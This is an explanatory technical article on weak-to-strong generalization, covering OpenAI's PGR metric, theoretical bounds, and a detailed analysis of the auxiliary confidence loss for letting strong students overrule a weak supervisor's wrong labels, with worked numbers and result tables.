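# Keeping strong models from learning a weak supervisor's errors: confidence losses, early stopping, label filtering and bootstrapping

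## What happens when a strong model is trained on a weaker model's mistakes?

Weak-to-strong generalization is the tendency of a capable model to outperform the less capable model that supplied its training labels. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term. It studied how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, a problem that had not yet fully arrived. Developers steer language models largely through human judgement. Raters mark some answers as better than others, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the better-rated ones. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad. Nobody can reliably rate a million lines of unfamiliar code, so some ratings will be wrong, and the model will train on those too.

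Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the rater and a large model in place of the future system. The small model is the weak supervisor, its predictions are the weak labels, and the large model is the strong student. Correct answers exist for every question in this setup, so an experimenter can measure how much damage the wrong labels do.

### The experiment and its score

Burns and colleagues started with a dataset of questions with known answers, called the ground truth, and split it in half, keeping related questions, such as those about the same passage, together. They took a small model that had been pretrained on a large body of text and finetuned it, meaning they trained it further, on the first half with the correct answers. The small model then answered the second half, and its answers became the weak labels. On the language tasks these were soft labels, which are probabilities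 such as 0.7 for "yes", rather than hard labels, which keep only the "yes".

Next they finetuned a large model on the second half, using the weak labels instead of the true ones, with no indication of which labels were wrong. Doing this with the standard loss and no countermeasure is called naive finetuning. Last, they finetuned another copy of the large model on ground truth. Its score is the strong ceiling, roughly what the large model can do with good labels. They scored every model against ground truth on the same test set.

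The summary statistic is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has gained 15 points out of a possible 30, so PGR is 0.5. PGR is 1 if the wrong labels didn't lower the student's accuracy below the ceiling model's, 0 if the student is no better than its supervisor, and negative if it is worse.

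PGR depends on the ceiling as well as the student. If the student stays at 75% but the ceiling rises to 95%, PGR drops to 0.43. The ratio also becomes meaningless when the supervisor is already about as good as the ceiling. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, left out four of its 25 datasets because all three models had near-perfect scores, which left no gap to recover.

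### Why a student can beat its labels at all

Training a strong student on weak labels could leave PGR at zero, because the training objective rewards the student for matching those labels, errors included. A student that matched its supervisor perfectly would give the same answer to every test question, so its PGR would be zero. Burns and colleagues expected naive finetuning to produce this result given unlimited training data. This differs from the familiar kind of overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. As EleutherAI pointed out, PGR is measured on a separate test set, so a student can score zero without memorising anything if it learns a general rule that reproduces the supervisor's errors on new questions.

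Burns and colleagues attribute the gains to pretraining. A large pretrained model already has internal representations that separate, for instance, approving reviews from hostile ones. Finetuning only has to indicate that the task needs this distinction, and labels with a fair number of errors can still do that. The model may have no existing representation that matches the supervisor's particular errors, which would make them slower to learn. In EleutherAI's Bayesian version of this idea, the weak labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's heuristics than for the truth, but the student starts with a prior that favours the truth. More data or longer training should then reduce the prior's influence.

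Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave a more concrete account. Picture each wrongly labelled example with its neighbours, such as paraphrases of the same sentence. If most of the neighbours carry correct labels, and the student tends to give similar inputs the same answer, then the student cannot reproduce the wrong label without also getting the neighbours wrong. Fitting the mistake costs more than it saves. Their bound makes this quantitative. Let α be the supervisor's error rate within a class, and let c measure how far sets of correctly labelled examples reach, through their neighbours, into the wrongly labelled ones. Apart from a term for inputs where the student's answers are unstable, the student's true error is at most

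(student's disagreement with the weak labels) + α(1 − 3c/2).

Without the neighbour structure, the last term would be just α. A large c makes it possible for the student to be more accurate than the labels.

Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews, using a deliberately crude rule as the supervisor. The rule labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative in the reverse case, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained sentence representation. They trained it five times and reported its worst result on each class. For truly negative reviews, the rule was wrong 11% of the time and the student at worst 4%, so the student improved on the rule in every run. For truly positive reviews, the rule was wrong 33% of the time and the student at worst 35%, so in at least one run the student made no net improvement.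 The measured c was 0.85 for the negative reviews and 0.50 for the positive ones. This difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but two classes in one dataset are weak evidence. They also noted that a student given only word counts could reproduce the rule exactly by putting all its weight on the two keywords.

A second line of theory measures the gain by what the student fails to fit. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, considered regression with squared error and proved that

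(student's true error) ≤ (supervisor's true error) − (misfit),

where misfit is the student's remaining error on the weak labels themselves. If the supervisor's mean squared error is 0.30 and the student is still 0.10 away from the weak labels after training, the student's true error is at most 0.20. With zero misfit the guarantee shrinks to nothing, which is the perfect-imitation case again. The proof is geometric. The student's possible functions form a convex set (the average of any two is also in the set), the truth lies in that set, and training finds the point of the set nearest to the supervisor. That nearest point is also closer to the truth than the supervisor was, by a version of Pythagoras's theorem. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to classification with cross-entropy, the loss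 that language-model classifiers normally use.

A student's failure to fit its supervisor's labels helps when it comes from errors that lie outside what the student can represent. If the student misses the labels because it was trained carelessly, there is no such guarantee. And if it could not reach the truth even with perfect labels, that shortfall reduces the gain. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that a simple linear student's gain exactly equals the part of the supervisor's error that it filters out, minus the error it would make on clean labels anyway. In one of the paper's examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two different worlds, but the student's error is 3 in the first and 6 in the second. The only difference is whether the supervisors' largest error falls inside the space the student can represent.

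In simplified networks with random features, a student can outperform its teacher by a large margin. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a student's error can fall at the best possible rate as data increases, even when its teacher's error does not fall. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) identifies cases where the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, and others where the improvement is smaller or absent. These proofs concern much simpler models than finetuned language models. They show that a student's accuracy is not limited in principle to its teacher's, but they can't be used to predict PGR on a given task.

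### Which errors a student copies

If supervisor accuracy does not determine the outcome, the kind of error must matter. A random error is unrelated to the input, as if someone had flipped labels by coin toss. The student has no rule to learn from such errors, and with enough data they average out. An input-dependent error is more likely on some inputs than on others. For example, a small model makes more mistakes on hard questions. A systematic error follows a pattern in the inputs, so a student can learn the pattern and repeat the mistake on new questions.

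Burns and colleagues described the errors in their weak labels as "instance-dependent", whereas most research on noisy labels assumes uniform noise. Lang and colleagues objected that even this description is arguably wrong, because there is no noise process when the labeller is a fixed model. Its label for a given input is either always right or always wrong. On that view, all of a model's errors follow some rule, and what matters is whether the particular student can learn that rule from the amount of data available.

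Burns and colleagues tested whether a student learns its supervisor's errors, using science exam questions and linear classifiers on features from a mid-sized model. The supervisor saw only some of the features and the student saw all of them, so by construction the student could reproduce all the supervisor's errors. The student barely improved on the supervisor. They then made a second set of labels by flipping correct answers at random until the accuracy matched the first set. A student trained on these labels was well above them in accuracy. Finally, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features, and the student's accuracy leveled off at about that supervisor's original accuracy because it had removed the random errors but kept the systematic ones.

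The same thing happened with full finetuning. When they flipped the labels of the longest prompts, an easy pattern to learn, the student fitted the errors much faster than it fitted a real weak model's errors. In the most extreme version, they wrote the supervisor's answer into each prompt, so the student could imitate it by copying a word. Average PGR fell to 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks.

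### OpenAI's results with naive finetuning

Errors from a real small model lie somewhere between these extremes, and only an experiment can show where. Burns and colleagues tested this on three kinds of task, using pretrained models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute.

The language tasks were 22 public datasets covering commonsense reasoning, ethics, sentiment and similar subjects, all converted to yes/no questions so that guessing gives 50% accuracy. Naive finetuning did well on these tasks. Even the weakest supervisors paired with far larger students gave a PGR above 20%, and for the largest students it was often above 50%. PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. Burns and colleagues did use early stopping in this baseline, choosing when to stop each language run by accuracy on held-out weak labels. They did not use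 it on the other two tasks.

In the chess task, the model had to produce the best move in a puzzle position, given the moves that led to it. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the gap between supervisor and student was small. For a fixed supervisor, PGR fell as the student grew, the reverse of the trend on the language tasks. Finetuning on labels from very weak supervisors even made some students play worse than they had before finetuning. PGR alone would not show this, because it doesn't take into account the student's performance before finetuning.

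The third task, reward modelling, is the closest of the three to how developers train assistants. A reward model scores a candidate reply to a conversation. It is trained on human comparisons, in which a person marks the better of two replies to the same conversation. The model turns its scores for the two replies into a probability that the second is preferred, σ(score₂ − score₁), where the logistic function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Developers then use the scores as the reward when they train the assistant by reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues left out that last stage and measured only how often the model picked the reply that people preferred, using OpenAI's ChatGPT comparison data. PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, even when supervisor and student were fairly close in size.

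Later results with open models are broadly consistent with this picture. EleutherAI used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 8 billion and found a positive PGR on all 21 datasets where a gap existed, although its default training loss already included a confidence term. Wen, Qiu and colleagues also use PGR in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two of them spent a week hand-tuning four earlier methods on public chat-preference data, and the best reached a PGR of 23%. The difference from OpenAI's 10% shouldn't be read as a measure of progress, because the models and data differ. Predicting which of two chat replies people prefer still seems hard for the older methods.

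### Agreement with the supervisor

PGR shows that a student fell short of its ceiling, but not whether copied errors caused the shortfall. To find out, Burns and colleagues measured student-supervisor agreement, the share of test questions on which the two give the same answer. On all three kinds of task, agreement under naive finetuning was consistently high and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy.

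An example shows why that is telling. Suppose the supervisor answers 60 of 100 yes/no questions correctly, and the student keeps 55 of those right answers and corrects 20 of the 40 wrong ones, which gives the 75% student from before. The two agree on 55 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so agreement is 75%. Because the supervisor has only 60 right answers, 75% agreement is enough to show that at least 15 of the shared answers are wrong. The student may not have copied all of these errors, since both models can get a hard question wrong independently. But the ceiling model in this example gets only 10 questions wrong, so the same large model avoids at least 10 of the 20 shared errors when it is trained on good labels.

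Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with the supervisor less, and that agreement fell most steeply on the questions the supervisor got wrong. This was surprising because a larger model has more capacity to fit whatever labels it gets. They suggested that it may be hard for pretrained models to fit the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited finetuning data. They did not take this as reassurance about human supervision, because future models may have learned from human text to predict human errors very well.

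Lower agreement with the supervisor is not in itself an improvement. On chess, agreement also fell as students grew, and so did PGR. Disagreeing with a wrong label on a yes/no question gives the right answer, but on a chess puzzle a student can reject the supervisor's bad move and play a different bad move.

Four kinds of countermeasure are meant to let the student learn what is useful in the weak labels without learning the errors. An auxiliary confidence loss adds a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own current predictions, even where they contradict the weak label. Early stopping ends training before the student fits the supervisor's errors, which Burns and colleagues saw happen within a single pass through the data. Filtering drops labels that look unreliable, based on the supervisor's confidence or, as in *Trust Functions* (2026), on a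 separate predictor that uses a model's internal activations. Bootstrapping replaces the single large step from weak to strong with a chain of increasingly large models, each of which labels the data for the next.

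## How does an auxiliary confidence loss let the student overrule a label?

The auxiliary confidence loss that Burns and colleagues used on their language tasks mixes the student's own current answer into the weak label, so a student that already favours one answer may keep it.

### The loss as a single mixed target

For a yes/no question, let w be the weak label, meaning the supervisor's probability that the answer is yes, and let s be the student's probability. The standard training loss is the cross-entropy between them:

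CE(s, w) = −w log s − (1 − w) log(1 − s).

This is smallest when s = w, so naive finetuning pulls the student's probability towards the supervisor's. Burns and colleagues added a second thing to train towards, the hardened prediction h, which is the student's own answer with the degree of confidence removed. If s is above a threshold t, h is 1, and otherwise h is 0. A weight a, between 0 and 1, divides the loss between the two:

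L = (1 − a) · CE(s, w) + a · CE(s, h).

The term with h is smallest when the student is completely certain of the answer it already favours. Because w and h appear only as multipliers in the cross-entropy, the two terms combine into one:

L = CE(s, (1 − a)w + ah).

The method is therefore ordinary finetuning on an edited label, and the edit changes during training because h depends on the student's current predictions. The code that Burns and colleagues released treats h as a constant when it computes each update, so the update moves the student towards the mixed target and ignores any change in h that moving s might cause.

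### A worked example

Suppose the correct answer is yes, but the supervisor leans towards no with w = 0.3. The student currently has s = 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5, so h = 1. The mixed target is

(1 − a) · 0.3 + a · 1 = 0.3 + 0.7a.

For cross-entropy, the pull on the student's log-odds, log(s/(1 − s)), equals the target minus s. Naive finetuning has a = 0, so the target is 0.3 and the pull is 0.5 downward from the student's current probability of 0.8. At a = 0.5 the target is 0.65, and the downward pull shrinks to 0.15. At a = 0.75 the target is 0.825, which is above the student's current probability, so training makes the student slightly more confident that the label is wrong. The pull changes direction when 0.3 + 0.7a = 0.8, at a of about 0.71.

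The student can overrule the label even if it loses confidence in its own answer. At a = 0.5 it becomes less sure of yes, but if its probability of yes settles at 0.65, it still answers yes, and accuracy depends only on the answer.

Hardening is essential here. If the target used the student's unhardened 0.8 in place of h, and training still treated it as a constant, the mixture would always lie between 0.3 and 0.8. Every update would lower the student's prediction toward 0.3, where it would end as before, only more slowly.

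### Why the student's early opinion matters so much

The following simplified illustration is not a result from the literature. It assumes that training can move s freely on this one question without affecting any other, and that training continues until s stops changing. The threshold stays at 0.5 and the weak label at 0.3. The table gives the final value of s for a student that initially leans towards yes and for one that initially leans towards no.

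| Weight a | Student starts at 0.8 | Student starts at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| 0.75 | 0.825 | 0.075 |

With a = 0.2, the student ends at the same prediction wherever it starts. If it starts at 0.8, its target is 0.44, so its prediction falls. When the prediction passes 0.5, h flips from 1 to 0, the target drops to 0.24, and the prediction settles there. With a = 0.75, there are two resting points, and the student settles at the one on the side of the threshold where it started.

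For this label, the second resting point appears once a exceeds about 0.29, because the target for a yes-leaning student is then above 0.5. For any weak label w below 0.5, the condition is a > (0.5 − w)/(1 − w). Overruling a supervisor that is more confident in no takes a larger a, about 0.44 for w = 0.1. Once a is above 0.5, even a label of exactly 0 can't change a yes-leaning student's answer to no.

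The loss does not depend on which answer is true, so the same mechanism also reinforces the student's mistakes. Suppose the correct answer in the example had been no. The weak label of 0.3 would have been a useful correction, but at a = 0.75 the student ends at 0.825, more confident in the wrong answer than when it started. The loss also does harm when the student initially shares the supervisor's mistake. If the correct answer is yes and the student starts at 0.4, it ends at 0.075, more certain of the error than the supervisor was.

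Favoring the student over the supervisor helps if the student is usually right when they disagree. On a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right in each disagreement. In the earlier example, a supervisor with 60% accuracy and a student with 75% accuracy disagree on 25 questions out of 100. The student is right on 20 of those and the supervisor on 5, so favoring the student preserves four correct answers for every wrong one. If the two were equally accurate, the student would be right on half of the disagreements, and the loss would reinforce as many errors as it prevented. The method therefore assumes that the student is already more accurate than the supervisor by the time a becomes large.

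In a real network, s can't vary independently for each question, because training on one question changes the answers to others. The neighbour effect that Lang and colleagues described can therefore lead the student to favour the correct answer to a mislabelled question before it becomes confident in either answer. If the supervisor gets a group of similar questions wrong, the student's early answers will probably match the supervisor's, and the loss will then reinforce them. A confidence loss should therefore help more with scattered mistakes than with systematic ones that the student learns early.

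### Ancestry: entropy minimisation and self-training

The idea of training a model towards its own confident answers comes from semi-supervised learning, where only some examples have labels. In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), Grandvalet and Bengio fitted a classifier to the labelled examples and added a penalty on the entropy of its predictions for the unlabelled ones. Entropy measures uncertainty. For a yes/no prediction, it is highest at a probability of 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 or 1. To keep the penalty low, the classifier has to place the boundary between the classes where there are few examples.

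This helps only if the classes divide at such a gap. Grandvalet and Bengio tested it on artificial data with two clusters of points. When each cluster was one class, the penalty reduced the average error from 14.9% to 14.1%, compared with 10.4% for a classifier that had all the labels. When the true boundary instead ran through the middle of both clusters, making the gap misleading, the penalty did almost no harm because cross-validation (repeatedly testing on held-out labelled examples) set its weight close to zero. Weak-to-strong training lacks that safeguard because the only labels available are the supervisor's, so cross-validation would select the weight that best reproduces the supervisor.

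EleutherAI noted that replacing h with s turns the added term of the confidence loss into an entropy penalty, provided that the gradient also passes through the target instead of treating it as a constant. Hardening commits the student to weak leanings much sooner than the entropy penalty does. At s = 0.55, the term with h pushes the log-odds up with a strength of 0.45 (before multiplying by a), while the entropy penalty pushes with only 0.05. At s = 0.8 the two are about equal, at 0.20 and 0.22.

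Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, applied the idea to labeled examples, some with wrong labels. Their training target was a weighted mixture of the given label and the network's current prediction. It had a soft version and a hardened version, and the hardened one has the same form as the loss above. They called the method bootstrapping. Weak-to-strong research now uses that word for the chain of increasingly large models, so "self-training target" is a clearer name.

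Reed and colleagues justified it by consistency. A wrong label tends to clash with what the network predicts for similar inputs, so the network can discount it. Training on the better targets that result improves the network, which then gets better at detecting labels that don't fit. They also warned that discounting labels too much could produce a "delusional agent".

"Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping" gave the network's own prediction little weight. On handwritten digits with some labels swapped in a fixed pattern, the best weight was 0.2 for the hardened version and 0.05 for the soft one, after initial training on the labels alone. On a facial emotion task, the hardened version raised accuracy from 85.3% to 86.8%, and the soft version raised it to 85.6%.

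Burns and colleagues set the weight on the student's own predictions as high as 0.75, which leaves the weak label only a quarter of the target. Such a high weight could probably work because pretraining had given the student knowledge it could use to disagree with the label, whereas an image network that has learned a task entirely from noisy labels has little such knowledge.

A later paper on noisy labels, *L2B* (2022), objected that Reed and colleagues used one hand-picked weight for every example. According to *L2B*, this doesn't stop a network from fitting wrong labels and can even produce poor corrections. The objection also applies to the 2023 loss, since a is the same for every question at a given step. Hardening adds to the problem because it discards how sure the student was. Suppose the supervisor is 95% sure the answer is no (w = 0.05) and the student is at 0.55. With a = 0.75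 and a threshold of 0.5, the target is about 0.76, so a nearly undecided student overrules a confident label. *L2B* instead uses a small validation set to guide training, which is an option only if someone can vouch for the labels in that set.

### The weight and the warm-up

Burns and colleagues capped the weight a at 0.75 for their largest students and 0.5 for the rest. They tuned their methods on smaller models and on eight of the 22 language datasets. A higher weight for larger students makes sense if those students are more often right when they disagree with the supervisor.

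They raised the weight on the confidence loss linearly from zero to its full value over the first 20% of training. They gave no reason for this warm-up, but the older papers offer two. Grandvalet and Bengio expected that slowly raising the weight on the entropy penalty would help keep training from getting stuck in poor solutions. Reed and colleagues observed that a learner's predictions deserve more trust as it improves, and proposed that future work try a weight that changes over time.

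The student's starting state is another reason. To turn a language model into a yes/no classifier, Burns and colleagues replaced its final layer with one that has two outputs, and initialised those outputs with the model's existing weights for the characters "0" and "1". The student's first predictions therefore reflect little more than the model's tendency to continue a text with one character or the other. In the released code, however, the final layer starts at zero, so the student initially gives every question a probability of exactly 0.5 and h contains no information.

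The illustration with two resting points suggests that early in the warm-up, the label can still move the student from yes to no. With a weak label of 0.3, the student can keep answering yes only once a exceeds 0.29. On the 2023 schedule, this happens about 8% of the way through training if the maximum weight is 0.75, and about 11% if it is 0.5. The warm-up has to last long enough for the student to learn which task the labels describe, but end before it learns the supervisor's mistakes.

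The released code uses a different schedule by default. Its maximum weight is 0.5 and its warm-up lasts for 10% of training, though according to the accompanying notes, the settings are not exactly those of the paper. The weight rises gradually to 0.05 during the warm-up and then jumps to 0.5 in a single step.

### The threshold, and why free text is harder

If the threshold is fixed at 0.5 and the student drifts towards yes on every question, every h becomes 1 and the loss reinforces the drift. Burns and colleagues instead reset the threshold for each batch, the group of 32 questions used in one training step, so that exactly half of the batch was above it. In a batch of four questions with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the two highest would count as yes and the other two as no, even though all four are above 0.5. Only the order of the predictions affects h, so a general drift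 doesn't change it.

This assumes that half of the correct answers are yes. Burns and colleagues made that roughly true of their data. Where one class made up more than 55% of a dataset, they randomly dropped examples of that class until the two were equal. When they converted multiple-choice questions into yes-or-no questions, they kept as many wrong answers as right ones. Even with balanced data, a random batch of 32 usually doesn't contain exactly 16 questions whose answer is yes. The count is off by a little over two on average, so a student that ranked every question perfectly would still get about two wrong values of h per batch.

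A half-and-half threshold does much more damage when the data are unbalanced. If 90% of the correct answers are yes, a typical batch contains about 29 of them, and the threshold marks 13 of those as no. At a = 0.75, each of the 13 then has a target of at most 0.25, even if the supervisor is certain that the answer is yes. Burns and colleagues advised estimating the proportion from the supervisor's predictions in such cases, and their code does so. If the weak labels in a batch average 0.7, it counts 70% of the batch as yes. This brings back some dependence on the supervisor, because if the supervisor predicts yes too often, h will be yes too often as well.

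The adaptive threshold had little or no effect for most model pairs and datasets, but made a significant difference in a few settings. It also makes each question's target depend on the other examples in the batch. EleutherAI, which processed one example at a time, instead used the median of the student's last 32 predictions as the threshold.

None of this is easy to apply to free-text answers. "Yes" means the same thing throughout a dataset, so it makes sense to sort the questions by s and split the list in the middle. But each open question has its own set of possible answers, so there is no proportion of the batch that should receive any one of them. Burns and colleagues considered their balancing practical only for classification with few classes.

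Even without the balancing, the loss would be hard to apply to essay questions, because the hardened prediction would be the student's own essay. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Once the student's essay and the supervisor's essay diverge, there is no shared next token at which to mix the two. They may also differ in wording while agreeing on the substance, and a token-by-token loss would treat that as disagreement. Reed and colleagues did apply their target to detecting objects in images, which is more complex than predicting a single class, but they could break each image down into a fixed list of candidate locations, each with its own yes/no question, and prose has no such list.

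Burns and colleagues also tried a target proportional to the product of the two models' probabilities, which comes to 0.63 in the worked example. They thought it might be adaptable to generated text because it needs no threshold and doesn't depend on the rest of the batch. In their preliminary experiments, however, it performed worse than the hardened version. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2025) later extended the 2023 work from classification to generation.

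## How much does the confidence loss help, and when does it fail?

On OpenAI's language tasks, the auxiliary confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. In the earlier example, with a supervisor at 60% accuracy and a ceiling of 90%, raising PGR from 25% to 80% would raise the student's accuracy from 67.5% to 84%. On many of the 22 datasets, Burns and colleagues recovered nearly the whole gap even with the smallest supervisors. But with smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning.

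The settings were tuned only on smaller models, so they were not chosen to suit the model that gave the best result. But the methods were checked against ground truth many times during development, which people supervising a model more capable than themselves could not do. Other methods did better than the confidence loss on some tasks. Bootstrapping gave the best result on chess, and extra unsupervised training on the task's own text gave the best result on reward modelling.

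### Where the gain starts from

Burns and colleagues also write that GPT-4, naively finetuned on labels from a GPT-2-level model, typically recovers about half the gap. This is higher than the 25% median for the most unequal pair of models, probably because the two figures refer to different supervisors. PGR under naive finetuning rises with the size of the supervisor, and a GPT-2-level supervisor could be much larger than the smallest one. They report nearly 80% with the confidence loss in both comparisons, so the loss added about 55 points for the most unequal pair and about 30 for the GPT-2-level supervisor.

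Both numbers are differences between medians. The median dataset under naive finetuning may not be the median dataset under the confidence loss, so a typical dataset did not necessarily gain 55 points.

On seven of the datasets, Burns and colleagues also tested a prompting baseline, putting a few weakly labeled examples in the student's prompt instead of finetuning it. For the largest students, this matched or beat naive finetuning, but finetuning with the confidence loss did better still. With five correctly labeled examples in the prompt, the largest models were competitive with full finetuning on many tasks. These models evidently knew most of what the tasks required before any training on them, which is when reinforcing the student's own answers should help. OpenAI's models had also been pretrained on text by people who could do such tasks. Burns and colleagues warned that this may make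 the knowledge artificially easy to elicit, compared with knowledge that no human has written down.

### Fewer copied mistakes

Burns and colleagues found that the confidence loss significantly reduced the student's agreement with the supervisor, mostly on questions the supervisor got wrong. This is what we would expect if the loss works by letting the student overrule wrong labels. The loss also reduced the decline in accuracy that they saw late in training.

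In a handful of the most successful cases, the student was right more often than it agreed with its supervisor. On yes/no questions, this means the student corrected more than half of the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose the supervisor is wrong on 40 questions out of 100, and the student corrects C of those and keeps K of the supervisor's right answers. The student's accuracy is K + C and its agreement with the supervisor is K + (40 − C), so accuracy is higher exactly when C is above 20. In the other cases, the student was also wrong on at least half of the questions the supervisor got wrong, though some of them may have been hard for both models.

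Burns and colleagues tried several general ways to restrain the student from fitting its labels, including stronger weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and low-rank updates, which limit how much finetuning can change each layer. They also tried a version of cross-entropy designed for noisy labels. None of these methods improved results significantly, though Burns and colleagues did not tune each one thoroughly. This loose comparison suggests that the confidence loss helps more because its target includes the student's own answer than because it restrains the student.

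### Errors that are easy to copy

Burns and colleagues also tested errors that follow different patterns from a real small model's. They built several sets of labels, flipping enough correct answers in each to match a real supervisor's error rate. In one set they flipped answers at random. In the others they flipped the answers to the longest prompts, the shortest prompts, the questions on which the ceiling model was least sure, or the questions it got right with the most confidence.

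Generalization varied widely between these label sets, although all were equally accurate. With a real supervisor's labels, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it began to learn the errors. The confidence loss reduced this decline. With random flips, accuracy often improved throughout training, so there was little decline for the loss to prevent. The loss is poorly suited to the errors on long prompts because its weight rises gradually from zero, and the student can quickly learn the pattern before the loss has much effect.

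The hardest test wrote the supervisor's answer into each prompt, and naive finetuning recovered almost nothing there. With the confidence loss, average PGR was 0.046 ± 0.108, compared with about 0.8 on the unaltered tasks. The loss produced real gains on several tasks but could do little on most. Once a student has learned to repeat the answer in the prompt, its hardened prediction is the supervisor's answer, and the extra term makes it more certain of that answer.

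How much weight to give the 80% therefore depends on whether human errors are more like those of a small language model or like the answer written into the prompt. Burns and colleagues leaned towards the second possibility for future systems, which may be very good at predicting human errors. They were somewhat reassured that the loss still helped a little when copying was trivial. But the fall from 0.8 to 0.046 is large, and it is the most direct evidence in their paper against relying on the method.

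### Conditions under which the loss does harm

When the student is only slightly better than the supervisor, favoring its answers where the two disagree helps little. Suppose the supervisor gets 80 questions out of 100 right, the student gets 82 right, and they disagree on 12. The student is right on 7 of those and the supervisor on 5, so favoring the student gains 7 correct answers and loses 5. In the earlier example, where the gap was larger, it gained 20 and lost 5. While a student is still learning the task, favoring its answers may lose more correct answers than it gains for part of the training run, which could explain why the confidence loss did slightly worse than naive finetuning for smaller students.

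The confidence loss can also fail when classes are unbalanced. If 90% of the answers are yes, a student can be confident and usually right by answering yes to everything, and rewarding confidence makes it more likely to learn to do so. Burns and colleagues saw negative results with confidence losses when the data were highly unbalanced and when they left out their rebalancing procedure.

The loss also failed on some datasets where larger models did worse than smaller ones even with correct labels. On these datasets, a student's own predictions become less reliable as the student grows, yet OpenAI's loss gave those predictions the most weight in the largest students.

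A developer without ground truth would struggle to notice two of these conditions in advance, because the weak labels don't show how much better the student is than the supervisor or whether larger models do worse on the task. The labels do give at least a rough estimate of the class balance.

### Penalties on doubt, and the product of two opinions

Burns and colleagues tried two simpler ways to reward confidence. With s again standing for the student's probability of yes, one was to add the entropy

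−s log s − (1 − s) log(1 − s),

and the other was to add the squared-distance term

−(s − 0.5)².

The entropy term appears in the paper with the opposite sign, which would reward doubt. With the sign corrected, both terms are smallest when s is 0 or 1. Both helped in preliminary experiments that trained only a linear classifier on top of a frozen model. With full finetuning, they generally did worse than the loss with hardened predictions.

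Part of the reason may be that the entropy penalty hardly pushes an undecided student, as the earlier comparison showed. The squared-distance penalty is weaker still, with a push on the log-odds of only about 0.02 at s = 0.55 and 0.10 at s = 0.8. A student that leans only slightly toward the correct answer therefore gets little help from either penalty against a wrong weak label.

The product loss has a different weakness. Its target is

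ws / (ws + (1 − w)(1 − s)),

where w is the weak label. In terms of odds, the ratio of the probability of yes to that of no, the target is the student's odds multiplied by the supervisor's. A weak label of 0.3 has odds of 0.43. For a student at 0.8, the target is 0.63, so the student moves down. Once it reaches 0.63, the target is 0.42, and the target keeps falling ahead of it. If training could move this one answer freely for as long as it liked, the student would end up certain of no. The product loss can therefore postpone the student's surrender to the label but cannot prevent it, whereas the hardened target can hold the student at yes for good.

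Postponing may still help when training is short. In preliminary experiments, the product loss consistently beat naive finetuning on two language tasks. Replacing the product with a geometric mean did not improve results further. For an isolated question, the student would then settle at the weak label.

### A weight that varies with the question

In place of a single weight for every question, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, proposed an adaptive weight for image classifiers, which should be higher when the student is more confident in its own answer. They replaced a with

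β = exp(CE(s, h)) / [exp(CE(s, h)) + exp(CE(s, hw))],

where h is the student's hardened answer and hw is the supervisor's.

As printed, this formula does the opposite of what is described. If the student gives yes a probability of 0.8 and the supervisor's answer is no, then exp(CE(s, h)) is 1/0.8 = 1.25 and exp(CE(s, hw)) is 1/0.2 = 5, so β is 0.2. At a probability of 0.95, β drops to 0.05. The more confidently the student disagrees, the less weight its prediction gets, and β cannot exceed 0.5. With a minus sign inside each exponential, β would be 0.8 and 0.95, which fits the description. The formula is probably misprinted, and the measured results depend on what the code computed.

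Those results are consistently positive but small. Guo and colleagues gave many of their students correct labels alongside the weak ones, so the tests that used weak labels alone are closer to the problem here. In five pairings of different network designs on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, the adaptive weight beat the fixed one by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. Adding a confidence term at all sometimes mattered more than making its weight adaptive. In the pairing with the widest gap, the supervisor had 66.9% accuracy, and the student reached 73.3% with plain imitation, 74.5% with the fixed weight and 74.7% with the adaptive weight. The adaptive version also has a practical advantage, because its results varied less with its remaining setting than the fixed version's did with *a*.

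The most recent comparison of the two versions by another group appears to be *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, October 2025), which used both as baselines for its own method. The table gives percent accuracy on the tests where supervisor and student saw the same kind of data, averaged over ten runs for the images and three for the reviews.

| Task and models | Supervisor | Naive | Fixed weight | Adaptive weight | Ceiling |
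|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, AlexNet to DINO | 54.9 | 66.8 | 68.3 | 67.9 | 74.5 |
| Amazon reviews, Llama 1B to 8B | 69.7 | 70.2 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 71.3 |
| Amazon reviews, Qwen 0.5B to 7B | 67.7 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 68.1 | 69.4 |

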